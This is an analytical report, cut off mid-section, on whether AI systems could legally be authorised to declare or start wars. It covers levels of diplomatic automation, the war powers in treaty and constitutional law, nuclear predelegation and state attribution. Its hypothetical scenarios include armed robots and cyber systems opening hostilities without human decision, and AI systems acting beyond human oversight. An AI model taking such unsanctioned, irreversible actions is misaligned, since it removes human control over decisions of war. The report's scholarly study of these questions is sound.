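# Can an AI system be authorised to declare war, and what accountability would full diplomatic automation leave?

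## Diplomatic automation and the acts that begin a war

Diplomatic automation is the use of AI systems for the work of diplomats and foreign ministers, from drafting messages to negotiating and choosing how to respond to another state. Most current systems are office software. In full diplomatic automation, an AI system would select and carry out all of a state's foreign policy, including declarations of war, without a human approving each step. No government has said that it runs such a system. The idea still matters because it raises old questions about the war power in an extreme form: whether a state's law could give that power to a machine, whether doing so could be legitimate or safe, and who would be accountable for the wars that followed.

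"Declaring war" can mean a cabinet's decision to fight, a vote in parliament, the note an ambassador delivers, or the first bombing. An AI system could take over any one of these acts and leave the rest to humans, and the objections are different for each.

### Selva-Radov's five levels

Rohan Selva-Radov's *Automatic Diplomatic* (2023) sorts diplomatic AI systems into five levels, modelled on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. The scale has no official standing, but it is useful here because it gives declarations of war their own level. The examples below for Levels 1 to 3 are Selva-Radov's. He gave none for Levels 4 and 5, so the examples for those are only this report's own illustrations.

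| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists human diplomats when they ask | Drafts a letter, or suggests a strategy for trade talks |
| 2 | Handles some parts of diplomacy itself | Negotiates a prisoner exchange |
| 3 | Runs peacetime diplomacy under human oversight, choosing from a list that people wrote, towards a narrow goal | Picks whichever of inaction, expulsions or sanctions makes further Chinese surveillance flights into US airspace least likely |
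| 4 | Chooses and acts on any policy short of war, towards a broad goal | Told to improve national security, leaves a trade treaty and offers a neighbour an alliance |
| 5 | Runs all diplomacy, including declarations of war | Sends a rival an ultimatum that ends in war if the rival does not comply |

The biggest change comes between Levels 3 and 4. Level 4 removes the list of permitted moves that people write at Level 3, broadens the system's goal and ends oversight. Selva-Radov's worry about loosely worded goals starts to apply here. Human diplomats have a sense of how literally to take an instruction such as "avoid war", and he thought it hard to put that sense into a form a machine could use. Level 5 then adds one power to a system that already has nearly all the others.

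As far as they have disclosed, foreign ministries in 2026 are still at Level 1. The US State Department's chatbot has reached 62,000 employees, who use it for research and drafting, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. A departmental playbook from July looks ahead to software agents that would help with cables without being asked, according to International Business Times UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026).

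### Four acts

Going to war involves at least four separate acts: deciding that the state will fight, authorising that decision in domestic law (in many countries by a vote of the legislature), announcing to the opponent that the two states are or soon will be at war, and starting hostilities. A declaration of war, in the strict sense, is the third act, a formal statement by a state that it is at war with another, or will be if a stated condition is met. "Resort to force" is a broader term for a state's decision to begin using armed force, whether or not it declares war.

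States have performed these acts in different orders and have often left one out. Japan attacked the United States on 7 December 1941, and the next day President Roosevelt asked Congress to declare that a state of war had existed since the attack. An essay from the Hoover Institution stresses that this wording asked Congress to recognise a war rather than begin one. For the United States, hostilities came first, and Congress then authorised and declared war in a single vote.

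Deciding on war, declaring it and starting hostilities carry different weight, so it matters which of these a machine does. A chatbot that types up a declaration after a cabinet has agreed on war does nothing constitutionally new. A system that chooses war and leaves an ambassador to type the declaration has taken over the decision, which is what most people care about, even though a human signs the document. An automated gun that opens fire on a foreign patrol may start hostilities when no human or machine has decided on war.

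### The declaration and the ultimatum

Hague Convention III of 1907 contains the treaty rule on declarations of war. The introduction on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, *Hague Convention (III) on the Opening of Hostilities, 1907*, traces the treaty to the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904 without a declaration. The Institute of International Law, a society of jurists, adopted a resolution on the subject in 1906. The Second Hague Conference produced the treaty the next year, and it has been in force since January 1910.

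Article I, in the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, commits the parties not to open hostilities against each other without "previous and explicit warning". The warning can be either a declaration of war that gives reasons or an ultimatum stating that war will follow if a demand is not met. Under Article II, the belligerents must also notify neutral states without delay. The state of war has no effect on a neutral until it receives this notice, which can be sent by telegram, unless the neutral clearly knew about the war already.

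Article I sets no minimum interval between warning and attack. A system that sent its declaration one second before launching missiles would defeat the purpose of the rule while arguably complying with its wording. The article also does not specify which person or office must issue the warning. It refers only to the contracting powers, so it is unclear when a machine's message would count as a message from one of them.

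The demand for reasons might be harder for a machine to meet. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, the international lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) warn that a state relying on machine learning may be unable to explain why it used force, where in the past it was at most unwilling. They add that if programmers can build a system that explains its recommendations, the state might explain its use of force better than governments usually do.

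Britain used the conditional form on 3 September 1939, two days after Germany invaded Poland. It had warned Berlin on 1 September and received no reply. The British ambassador was to deliver a second note at 9 a.m. on 3 September. Its text was telegraphed to the prime minister of New Zealand and appears in NZETC's *Documents Relating to New Zealand's Participation in the Second World War 1939–45*. Unless London received satisfactory assurances by 11 a.m. that Germany had stopped its attack and would promptly withdraw, a state of war would exist "as from that hour". No assurance came, so in law the war began at 11 a.m. Papers Past's *Allies at War with Germany* records that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, announced it in a broadcast a quarter of an hour later.

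So a declaration can take effect when a condition is met, with no further decision at the moment war begins. The ultimatum worked this way only because no reply arrived. The assurances had to be *satisfactory*, so if Berlin had offered at 10.50 to halt its troops where they stood, ministers would have had to decide whether the offer was good enough, and could have extended the deadline if they were unsure. This counts against treating the ultimatum as a precedent for letting a machine start a war.

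Britain also had to interpret Germany's silence. On 2 September, according to History of Government's *Diplomatic countdown to war* (2019), the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, at first took the lack of a German reply as a hopeful sign that Hitler might be considering the British warning, but his hope faded as the day went on. A state could let a machine compose and send the ultimatum, or it could send the ultimatum itself and let the machine judge the reply. In a case like 10.50, judging the reply would amount to deciding on war, even though it looks like a clerical job.

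### What the UN Charter changed

Hague Convention III regulated how states began a war but did not restrict their freedom to begin one. The United Nations Charter of 1945 removed most of that freedom. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The Council can also authorise force itself. Customary law requires that force in self-defence be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether a state may use force before an attack occurs. Deeks and colleagues note that many accept this when the attack is imminent, and some lawyers would allow it earlier.

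States sometimes break the prohibition on using force. O'Connell (2025) calls Russia's attempt to conquer Ukraine in 2022 the most serious breach since 1945. She concedes that on a purely positivist view, in which law rests on what states do and accept, violations on this scale could end the rule. But she holds that it remains in force as a peremptory norm, one that binds states whatever they do or agree among themselves. States that use force mostly behave as if they need a legal excuse, which fits her conclusion better than the idea that the rule no longer exists.

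Declaring war does not give a state a legal right to fight. A state under armed attack may fight back without a declaration, and a declaration by a state that has not been attacked would probably itself count as an unlawful threat of force.

Declarations have accordingly become rare. Gibler and Miller (2023) count 153 in the 1940s and seven from the 1950s through the 2010s. Those figures exaggerate the change, because the two world wars, in which dozens of states declared war on one another, account for nearly three quarters of the declarations in their data. From the 1840s through the 1900s, there were never more than eight in a decade. The share of wars that were formally declared is a better measure, and it also shows a real break. Until the late 1940s, states declared about half of all interstate wars, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *The Human Condition and the Laws of War*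 (2018), an article based on an interview with the political scientist Tanisha Fazal.

Fazal argues that states stopped declaring war to escape the growing burden of the laws of war (the rules on how to fight). Without a declaration, it stays unclear whether those rules apply. Irajpanah and Schultz (2021) argue instead, in *Off the Menu*, that the new norms against war changed what a declaration meant. It came to signal extreme aims, which made escalation harder to manage and allies harder to recruit, while a self-defence claim under Article 51 offered a more attractive way to justify the same operation. In their favour, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to any armed conflict between their parties, declared or not, so a state gains less by not declaring war than Fazal's explanation requires. Still, states could easily have had both motives.

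A declaration still has some legal effects. It brings the Geneva Conventions into operation even if no one has fired a shot. It also fixes a date for the start of the war, notifies neutral states, and in some countries gives the government wartime powers it otherwise lacks. These effects are modest compared with those of the fighting itself. If either explanation for the decline is right, a competent Level 5 system pursuing its state's interests would do as human governments do and fight without declaring war, so it would hardly ever use the power that sets it apart from Level 4.

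### How much "short of war" allows

That makes the boundary of Level 4 more important than it looks. A Level 4 system may adopt any policy "short of war", a limit that could naturally be read as excluding either declared war alone or any use of armed force. Three cases test both readings.

In a blockade, warships stop traffic to and from another state's ports. On the first reading, a Level 4 system could order one, since a blockade needs no declaration of war. On the second reading, it could not, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces, whether or not war has been declared. In practice, labels make the distinction less clear. In October 1962, the United States put a naval cordon around Cuba and called it a quarantine, partly because "blockade" suggested an act of war. A system trained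 on the diplomatic record would have a respectable precedent for treating a blockade as a measure short of war.

Destructive cyber operations are harder to classify. Selva-Radov imagined Russia following an AI system's advice to sabotage Poland's internet infrastructure as punishment for supplying tanks to Ukraine. Russia could do this without declaring war or sending soldiers across a border. Whether the operation counted as an armed attack would depend on how much damage it did. Poland's allies would have few precedents to guide their response, and Selva-Radov worried that they would struggle to deter Russia without provoking it further.

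If the victim has automated its own defences, the humans may have even less time to find one. Deeks and colleagues say that for an automatic reply to a cyber attack to be lawful, programmers must get the software to distinguish an armed attack from a lesser use of force or some other unlawful intervention, choose a response of the matching legal kind, and keep that response necessary and proportionate. They expect software to detect live cyber attacks fairly well, but think it will be much harder to get it to assess proportionality. If two states both run such systems, they warn, the states could find themselves in an armed conflict without immediately knowing it. An aggressor might even start such a conflict deliberately by routing an attack through a third country's critical infrastructure, so that the victim's automatic reply hits the third country and draws it into the fight.

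Mobilisation, the last case, passes both readings. A state that calls up its reserves and moves them towards the frontier stays on its own soil and uses no force against anyone. Yet Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July 1914 brought a German ultimatum the next day and a German declaration of war the day after that. A mobilisation can also be a bluff. Deeks and colleagues cite Iraqi troop movements towards Kuwait in the 1990s as posturing that a prediction algorithm would have to distinguish from a real plan to attack. A Level 4 system that mobilised as a bargaining move would rely on the other side, or its software, to interpret the move correctly.

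A stricter rule could bar the system from any move that might lead to war, but at a tense moment even sanctions or expulsions might lead to war. The rule would therefore either leave the system with almost nothing to do or require it to forecast how other states will react. Deeks and colleagues doubt that such forecasts would be reliable, because states resort to force in such varied circumstances and the armed attacks since 1945 are too few to make good training data.

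A more practical safeguard is to give the diplomatic system no authority over the armed forces. A blockade needs ships, so a system without authority over the navy could not impose one. This works less well for cyber operations, which need little more than a network connection and the right tools, and it does not prevent purely diplomatic provocations. So a Level 4 system could still start a war, although it would lack the power to declare one, which is the least consequential of the four acts.

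### Two routes into the decision

AI can affect whether a state fights even if nobody builds a Level 4 or Level 5 system. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect existing kinds of AI to influence the decision in two ways.

In automated self-defence, a system detects a presumed attack and responds with force without waiting for a human. Examples include automated replies to cyber attacks and volatile encounters between autonomous vehicles in the air or under water. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) takes up a scenario from a *New York Times* blog that shows how little might trigger such a response. Russian and Estonian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet on their common border in the snow. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot classes the shots as an attack, and in under a second both robots open fire on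 the opposing soldiers, leaving a dozen dead or injured without anyone in either capital having made a decision.

The other route is decision support, in which software informs or advises leaders, for example by estimating how likely a rival is to attack or what the consequences of a strike would be, and humans make the final decision on whether to fight. Erskine and Miller cite reports that contractors have already tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks, including work with US special forces on Taliban attacks. The danger is that leaders will defer to the software, because people tend to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias. Erskine and Miller think that fluent language models make this worse by seeming to reason and deliberate.

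Automated self-defence affects the start of hostilities and can bypass the other three acts. Decision support influences the decision to go to war but leaves the formal steps to humans. Full diplomatic automation would go further than both, because the machine would choose war as a matter of policy, without an incoming attack to trigger the choice or a human to accept or reject its advice.

Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", a stronger claim than their evidence supports, and they grant elsewhere in the article that the proposition remains speculative. Their point about regulation is better supported, since international talks on military AI have dealt almost entirely with weapons and the conduct of war. The political declaration on military AI that 51 countries had signed by November 2023 discusses weapons systems and refers states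 to the law on how to fight. A "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported in Seoul in September 2024 goes a little further by mentioning the UN Charter and the risk that AI will lower the threshold for conflict, but it is not binding. Governments have converged on a firmer position only on nuclear weapons, with the United States, Britain and France all pledging to keep the decision to use them under human control.

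## Delegating the war power under national constitutions

Hague Convention III does not specify who must issue a state's warning of war, so whether an AI system could issue it, or make the decision behind it, depends first on that state's own law. The first question is who holds the power to go to war, then whether the holder may delegate it, and finally whether a machine can receive it. The United States has the richest record on these questions. Congress has delegated the power in broad terms since the 1950s, always to a president, and no court has stopped it. No court has yet had to consider delegation to a machine.

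### Who holds the power

The US Constitution gives Congress the power "To declare War" and makes the President commander-in-chief. An early draft at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 would have let Congress "make" war. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed "declare" instead, so that the President could still repel sudden attacks. *Delegating War Powers*, a history in the *Southern California Law Review*, collects the arguments for denying him the rest of the war power. George Mason wanted to make it harder to go to war. James Wilson later told Pennsylvania's ratifying convention that no single man, and no single body of men, could involve the country in war. These men thought war should be hard to start, whereas the usual reason for giving the decision to a machine is speed.

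Presidents have often used military force without authorisation from Congress. Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without its express authority and called the operation a police action. In 2026, President Trump decided on hostilities with Iran without first obtaining a declaration of war or any other authorisation from Congress. In both cases a human made the decision, but the Constitution gives the power to declare war to Congress. If anyone ever delegates this decision to an American AI system, it will probably be a president.

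In Britain, the war power belongs to the Crown, and ministers exercise it under the royal prerogative, the Crown powers that need no statute. Since the House of Commons voted on Iraq in 2003, governments have broadly accepted a convention that MPs should debate military action beforehand. The convention is not law, and Theresa May ordered air strikes on Syria in 2018 without a vote.

Article 35 of the French constitution requires Parliament to authorise a declaration of war. When the government sends forces abroad without declaring war, it must inform Parliament within three days but needs a vote only if the operation lasts more than four months. Because states have largely stopped declaring war, the stricter rule for declarations hardly ever applies.

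Germany's Basic Law, by contrast, gives no institution a free choice to go to war, so a chancellor could not delegate that choice to a machine. Article 26 makes it unconstitutional to prepare a war of aggression. Article 115a provides for a "state of defence" when German territory is under armed attack or about to be. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, must determine that this condition is met, by a two-thirds majority and with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

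A British prime minister would face the fewest legal obstacles to delegating the war power to an AI system, because there is no statute to amend and the law requires no vote. Parliament could legislate to stop the delegation, but only if it knew about it.

### What Congress may pass on

Article I of the US Constitution vests "All legislative Powers" in Congress, and the courts infer that Congress may not give them away. This rule, the nondelegation doctrine, is weak in practice. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required only that Congress give whoever acts under the statute an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and some boundaries. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025).

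The case behind that comment, the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), illustrates how little the test demands. Congress had told a regulator to charge telecommunications companies whatever was "sufficient" to subsidise services for poor and rural customers, among others. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. It read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum, and noted that the statute defines who should benefit and which services qualify.

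The Court also allows less discretion as the delegated power grows, which might suggest a strict standard for war, but it has tended to be more lenient in foreign affairs. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), it said that Congress could give a president more discretion there than in domestic matters. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in the 2025 case, wrote that the doctrine properly plays an "even more limited role" in national security, because the President has responsibilities and some independent authority in that field. This reasoning supports broad grants to presidents but not to a machine, which has no constitutional authority of its own.

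*Curtiss-Wright* also relied on historical practice, but *Delegating War Powers* finds in the record from 1789 that Congress seldom let anyone else decide whether to begin a war. In the conflicts with Tripoli (1802), Britain (1812), Algiers (1815) and Mexico (1846), Congress stated that a war existed and left the President to choose how to fight it. The naval "Quasi-War" with France, from 1798 to 1800, is the only foreign conflict before the twentieth century that a president fought on discretionary authority from Congress. Even then, the statutes let him extend hostilities that France had already begun.

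Congress sometimes refused to delegate its war power. In 1834, Andrew Jackson asked for power to seize French property because France had not paid American shipowners' claims. Henry Clay's Senate committee replied that it was not satisfied that Congress could constitutionally delegate the decision. As late as the Second World War, Congress "authorized and directed" Franklin Roosevelt to fight each enemy, which left him no choice about whether to do so.

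In January 1955, after Communist China had been shelling islands controlled by the Nationalists on Formosa (Taiwan), Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to respond. Within days Congress broke with its earlier practice and passed a resolution letting him use force "as he deems necessary" to protect Formosa. The resolution named no enemy and was to lapse when he judged the area secure. In 1957 Congress passed another resolution, endorsing force against Communist aggression anywhere in the Middle East. Senator William Fulbright called it a blank cheque, and it is still law.

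Eisenhower used neither of them, and seems to have wanted them mainly as signals to Beijing and Moscow. Congress gave Lyndon Johnson similar wording in the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of 1964, with two votes against it in the Senate and none in the House, and he used it to fight in Vietnam. Later presidents also fought both Iraq wars and the war in Afghanistan on delegated authority.

Senator Wayne Morse objected to the Formosa and Tonkin resolutions as "predated" declarations of war. Few colleagues agreed until the Vietnam War went badly, when prominent constitutional scholars also took up the argument. No court ruled on it, and a federal appeals court dismissed one challenge in 1972 as a political question, meaning one for Congress and the President to settle. A grant of war power could therefore be unconstitutional and still stand, because no judge would hear the case.

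*Delegating War Powers* concludes that the record supports neither the view that war is especially easy to delegate nor the view that Congress cannot delegate it at all. It suggests that, under the current test, Congress probably could not let a president start wars anywhere for any reason, but could easily authorise force against a particular threat or in a particular place. A Level 5 system would have the broader authority, and a statute granting that authority would probably fail even if it named the President instead of the machine.

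Some judges would allow Congress to give away more. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency-powers statute did not let the President impose tariffs. Justice Thomas, dissenting, argued that Congress may delegate any power except its core power to make the rules under which people can lose life, liberty or property. Gorsuch (2026), concurring with the majority, objected that Congress could then hand the power to declare war entirely to the President and might never get it back. Recovering it could be hard, because a president can veto the repeal and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him.

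Thomas's theory would still support delegation to a machine less well than delegation to a president. He noted that many of Congress's powers had once belonged to the British Crown, and he quoted the scholar Michael McConnell's inference that Congress may delegate such powers "back to the President". Transferring a power to software would not give it back to anyone, so a supporter would have to argue that the software is simply part of how the President acts, which is a claim about what machines are rather than what Congress may delegate.

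### From a president to seven commanders

Section 301 of the U.S. Code's *Title 3—The President* sets out a general procedure for delegating presidential functions. The president may empower the head of an executive department or agency, or any official there whose appointment needs the Senate's consent, to act without his further approval. He must make the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. He can revoke it at any time, and he remains responsible for what the official does. An AI system is neither the head of a department or agency nor a Senate-confirmed official, so section 301 does not authorise a president to delegate to one.

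A president might not need section 301 to delegate his power to use force, because *3 U.S.C. § 302* preserves any inherent right he has to delegate. A president who claims a constitutional power to use force without Congress could also claim that he may let others exercise that power for him, and that he need not publish the terms.

Eisenhower's predelegation of nuclear weapons is the closest precedent. In an authorisation of May 1957, he let the armed forces use them in defined circumstances when there was clearly no time for the President, or whoever was acting in his place, to decide. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), report that up to seven senior commanders held launch authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. Officers of that rank need Senate confirmation, so they arguably fit the list in section 301. But Feaver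 and Geers point out that these delegations were never published in the Federal Register, although they think the law required publication.

They nevertheless consider predelegation legally sound, and more so than a plan that would simply pass command down the military hierarchy if the President died. In their view, the instructions stand in for the order he would have given. The commander has conditional authority in practice, but legal authority stays with elected civilians, who can take back control once communications return.

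This account depends on the instructions matching what a president would have ordered, and some did not match well. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President had been killed or could not be found. In October 1968, Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions so that commanders could respond to one country without attacking the other, and so that a conventional attack would no longer trigger a nuclear response. If an attack had come before then, an officer who followed the instructions might have destroyed a country that had no part in it. One hopes a human officer would have hesitated, but a machine built to execute the same instructions might have had no way to detect the problem.

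Human commanders could also depart from what a president wanted. Curtis LeMay, who ran the US bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Eisenhower had seen this danger, so he wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked his defence secretary to brief the commanders, so that all of them would agree on the "letter and the spirit". A government could give a language model the same briefing, but it would then need to check whether the model had interpreted the spirit as the President meant it, and current methods for checking that are imperfect.

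Ashley Deeks has done the most to connect these orders with AI. In *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers* (2024), she warns that such delegations can blur political accountability and lead to acts the President did not intend. Lower officials also tend to be less sensitive to wider current foreign policy concerns. She found that Congress, and sometimes the President, does not know of every delegation in force.

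In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, an interview about a shorter follow-up paper, she suggests that automated self-defence may be the same type of delegation, with a machine replacing the military official. In one of her examples, a nuclear command system might determine on its own when to launch against an attack it classified as imminent. In the other, a cyber system might respond to an intrusion at a military base by triggering implants already hidden in the attacker's network, causing physical damage.

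Deeks says only that this "may" amount to delegation. If it does, an American president has delegated to something that section 301 does not cover and must rely on inherent power. If it is not delegation, section 301 does not apply, and a president could build such a system without publishing anything.

### Delegate or instrument

A government lawyer would probably argue that an automated system is an instrument, like a mine, so using one delegates nothing. An officer who lays a minefield has decided what will happen to anyone who walks into it, and no one thinks of the mine as the officer's delegate. On this view, humans likewise made the rule that the system applies, and the only legal question is whether they had the authority to make it.

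Courts have long accepted statutes that work in a similar way. In contingent legislation, the legislature decides what will happen if a condition is met, and leaves someone else to determine whether it has been. The leading American case is *The Brig Aurora* (1813). In 1810 Congress had let a ban on trade with Britain and France lapse, but provided that it would revive against either country if the other stopped violating America's neutral commerce and the President proclaimed the fact. Madison, by then President, proclaimed that France had stopped, so the ban revived against Britain. Officials seized the *Aurora*'s cargo, which had come from Liverpool, and its owner argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress could revive its own act conditionally as well as outright.

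Congress used the same technique for armed force in the No-Transfer Act of 1811. Meeting in secret, it authorised the President to use force in Spanish East Florida if any foreign government tried to occupy the territory. No one in Congress seems to have objected that this was a delegation. *Delegating War Powers* suggests that the Act might be better understood as a limited declaration of war that depended on an event, much like the British ultimatum of 1939.

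Article 115a(4) of the German Basic Law goes further by letting a state of defence take effect before anyone has determined that one exists. If German territory comes under armed attack and the competent authorities cannot act at once, the law treats the state of defence as having been determined and announced when the attack began. The Federal President announces that time as soon as circumstances permit.

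Article 115a(4) makes only a small part of going to war automatic. The state of defence moves command of the armed forces from the defence minister to the chancellor and allows emergency lawmaking, but it does not order anyone to fire. Under the next paragraph of the article, the Federal President may make declarations to other states about the state of defence, normally only with the Bundestag's consent. A machine could therefore detect the attack that triggers Article 115a(4) without gaining any power to fight or to declare war.

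In all these examples, the rule and the facts together determine the answer. The instrument view fails once the system has to make a judgement that the rule leaves open, because no human has made that judgement in advance. Trained systems complicate this distinction, because nobody wrote down the criteria a neural network uses to tell a missile attack from a satellite launch. In a sense, the network always adds something of its own. But people can usually find out later whether the object was a missile or a satellite, while no later discovery could settle in the same way whether war had been in the national interest. A system that judges the national interest is therefore acting as a delegate, even if its owners call it an instrument.

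There is also doubt about whether a machine's output can be a legal decision at all. An Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), bears directly on this. An official had keyed details into a template, and the resulting letter told Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office then said that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

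Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that here only the letter existed. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automated systems, and that an authority should not be able to disown what looked like its decision by pointing to what had been in an official's mind.

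On the majority's reasoning, a declaration of war that a machine wrote and sent unattended would not be a decision under domestic law. Either no one would have decided on war, or the decision would have been the earlier human one to switch the system on. A government might use this reasoning to disown the declaration, which is a good reason to prefer Kerr's view. The case concerned an ordinary letter template and does not bind courts outside Australia, so it settles little about war. But it shows how a court might reason if a legislature had said nothing about machines.

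Legislatures can give machines legal powers by statute, at least where the decision follows from rules, and they have already done so for minor matters. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to take benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Australia's Migration Act treats certain decisions by a computer program as the minister's own. German administrative law permits fully automatic decisions only where a legal provision allows them and the authority has no discretion to exercise. This rule matches the distinction between instrument and delegate almost exactly.

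In the United States, a statute might not be enough to delegate the war power to an AI system. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that an appointee who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States, whom the government must appoint in one of the ways the Constitution allows. Starting a war is surely an exercise of significant authority, so a government that called its system a delegate would be giving an officer's power to software, which cannot hold an office. If the government instead called the system an instrument, it would have to identify the human-made rule that the system applies, and a mandate as broad as Level 5 contains no such rule.

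A defender could reply that the President remains the officer, and that the system acts in his name for as long as he leaves it switched on. This is a fair answer if he can step in before anything irreversible happens, but under full diplomatic automation he may learn of a war only after it has begun. No court has considered these issues, and a court might well call them a political question.

### A statute that names the machine

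Suppose Congress authorised the President to use force against a named rival "when system S certifies condition C". Whether this would be lawful depends mostly on what C is.

Suppose first that C is "a missile launched from the rival's territory has struck American soil". This is close to *The Brig Aurora*. Congress has chosen the policy and the enemy, and S reports a fact that others can check. The statute easily supplies an intelligible principle. It adds little to the President's existing power, since he may already repel sudden attacks. Because it authorises force without commanding it, he can still decide against war. He would lose that choice if S could launch the response itself. Even then, S would be applying a rule that Congress had made, so this condition gives the instrument view its strongest case.

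A statute that authorises force when S certifies that C has occurred would do so even if the certificate were wrong. In 1810 Madison proclaimed that France had stopped violating American commerce, relying on a letter from the French foreign minister, but France went on seizing American ships. The trade ban still took effect against Britain and worsened the quarrel that led to war in 1812. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring both that C has occurred and that S has certified it, so that a mistaken certificate would confer no authority.

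If C is instead "an attack by the rival is imminent", it is still a claim about the world, but one that is much harder to check. If the United States strikes first and no attack comes, the strike may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. S could be wrong many times without anyone being able to prove it. The statute might still pass the intelligible-principle test, because it names the enemy and the danger, but S would be doing much more than reporting a fact.

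Finally, let C be "the national interest requires it". Congress used words almost as open in 2002, when it authorised George W. Bush to use force "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" to defend national security against the threat from Iraq. If the statute named a rival, a court following Cold War practice might accept similar breadth for a president. But S would be certifying a judgement that war is worthwhile rather than a fact, and Congress would have given that judgement to something that is not an officer and has no constitutional authority of its own. If the statute named no rival either, it would authorise war anywhere for any reason, and such a grant probably fails even for a president.

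The British Parliament could enact even this last version, because British courts cannot strike down its statutes, but the same law would be unconstitutional in Germany.

An American drafter could save the statute by requiring the President to approve each certificate before it took effect, which would make S an adviser. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the agency had relied on a private company's financial projections, and the challengers complained that it rubber-stamped them. The Supreme Court replied that the arrangement was lawful so long as the projections could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

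By that standard, a president who approved every certificate within seconds would have kept the decision for himself. The case was about telephone subsidies, and judges might expect more of a president choosing war, though nothing in the opinion would require them to.

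## When a machine's declaration is the state's act, and what the state then owes

A foreign ministry that receives a declaration of war will seldom know whether the sender's constitution allowed it, or whether a person or a machine chose to send it. International law has two easily confused sets of rules for this situation. Rules on representation determine who can commit a state by words, while rules on attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's own when that conduct breaks the law. A machine fits the rules on representation badly, because their drafters had people in mind. Its state would probably still have to pay for the war, because the rules on attribution are much broader.

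### Who can commit a state by words

Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their states to a treaty because of their office. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document in which the state designates a person to represent it, unless the states involved have shown they intend to do without one. If somebody with no authority agrees to a treaty, the agreement has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

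A state declares war alone, so its declaration is not a treaty. The nearest rules are the guiding principles on unilateral declarations that the International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew from past cases. Principle 4 lets heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers bind the state, and lets the state authorise "other persons" to do so within their own fields. The principles cover promises, such as France's in 1974 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so they apply to a declaration of war only by analogy.

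The International Court of Justice (2006) accepted that a justice minister's statement might in some circumstances bind her state, in a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) brought against Rwanda. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that kept disputes under the Convention out of court. In 2005 its justice minister told the UN Commission on Human Rights that Rwanda would shortly withdraw its "past reservations not yet withdrawn", and the DRC argued that this had legal consequences for the genocide reservation. But a statement can create an obligation only if it is clear and specific. The minister's statement named no treaty and set no date, so the Court treated it as a very general declaration of intent.

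A machine could easily issue a clear and specific declaration, such as an ultimatum with a demand and a deadline, as Britain did in 1939. But a machine is not a person, let alone a minister, so on a literal reading of these rules, a declaration it sent in its own name would commit nobody.

The system would probably send its messages in the foreign minister's name and through the ministry's usual channels, so the recipient could reasonably treat the declaration as the minister's. Showing that its own constitution forbade the arrangement would not help the sending state much. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. The note turned out to be void in Colombian law because he had no authority to make such a commitment, but the International Law Commission found that Colombia had not challenged it internationally.

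A state can escape a treaty on constitutional grounds only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Giving the war power to software might well be such a violation. But it would be manifest only to a state that knew software was involved, and the International Court of Justice held in 2002 that states have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional affairs. A government could also remove the doubt by notifying every embassy that the system speaks for it. It seems other states could then rely on what the system sent.

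Principle 8 makes a declaration void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. If the prohibition on force is such a norm, as O'Connell argues, an aggressive declaration of war could not give the declaring state any rights, whether a person or a machine wrote it. But the state receiving it would still have to decide whether an attack was coming.

Statements that fall short of declaring war may be a bigger risk. In 1998 Ugandan troops were in eastern Congo with the government's consent. That July, President Laurent Kabila published a statement about foreign forces leaving. The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) found that the DRC needed no particular formalities to withdraw its consent, but the Court thought Kabila's statement ambiguous and had to work out from later events when consent had ended. An automated diplomatic system that issued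 a similarly ambiguous statement could leave an ally's soldiers in the country unlawfully.

### The rule for automated contracts

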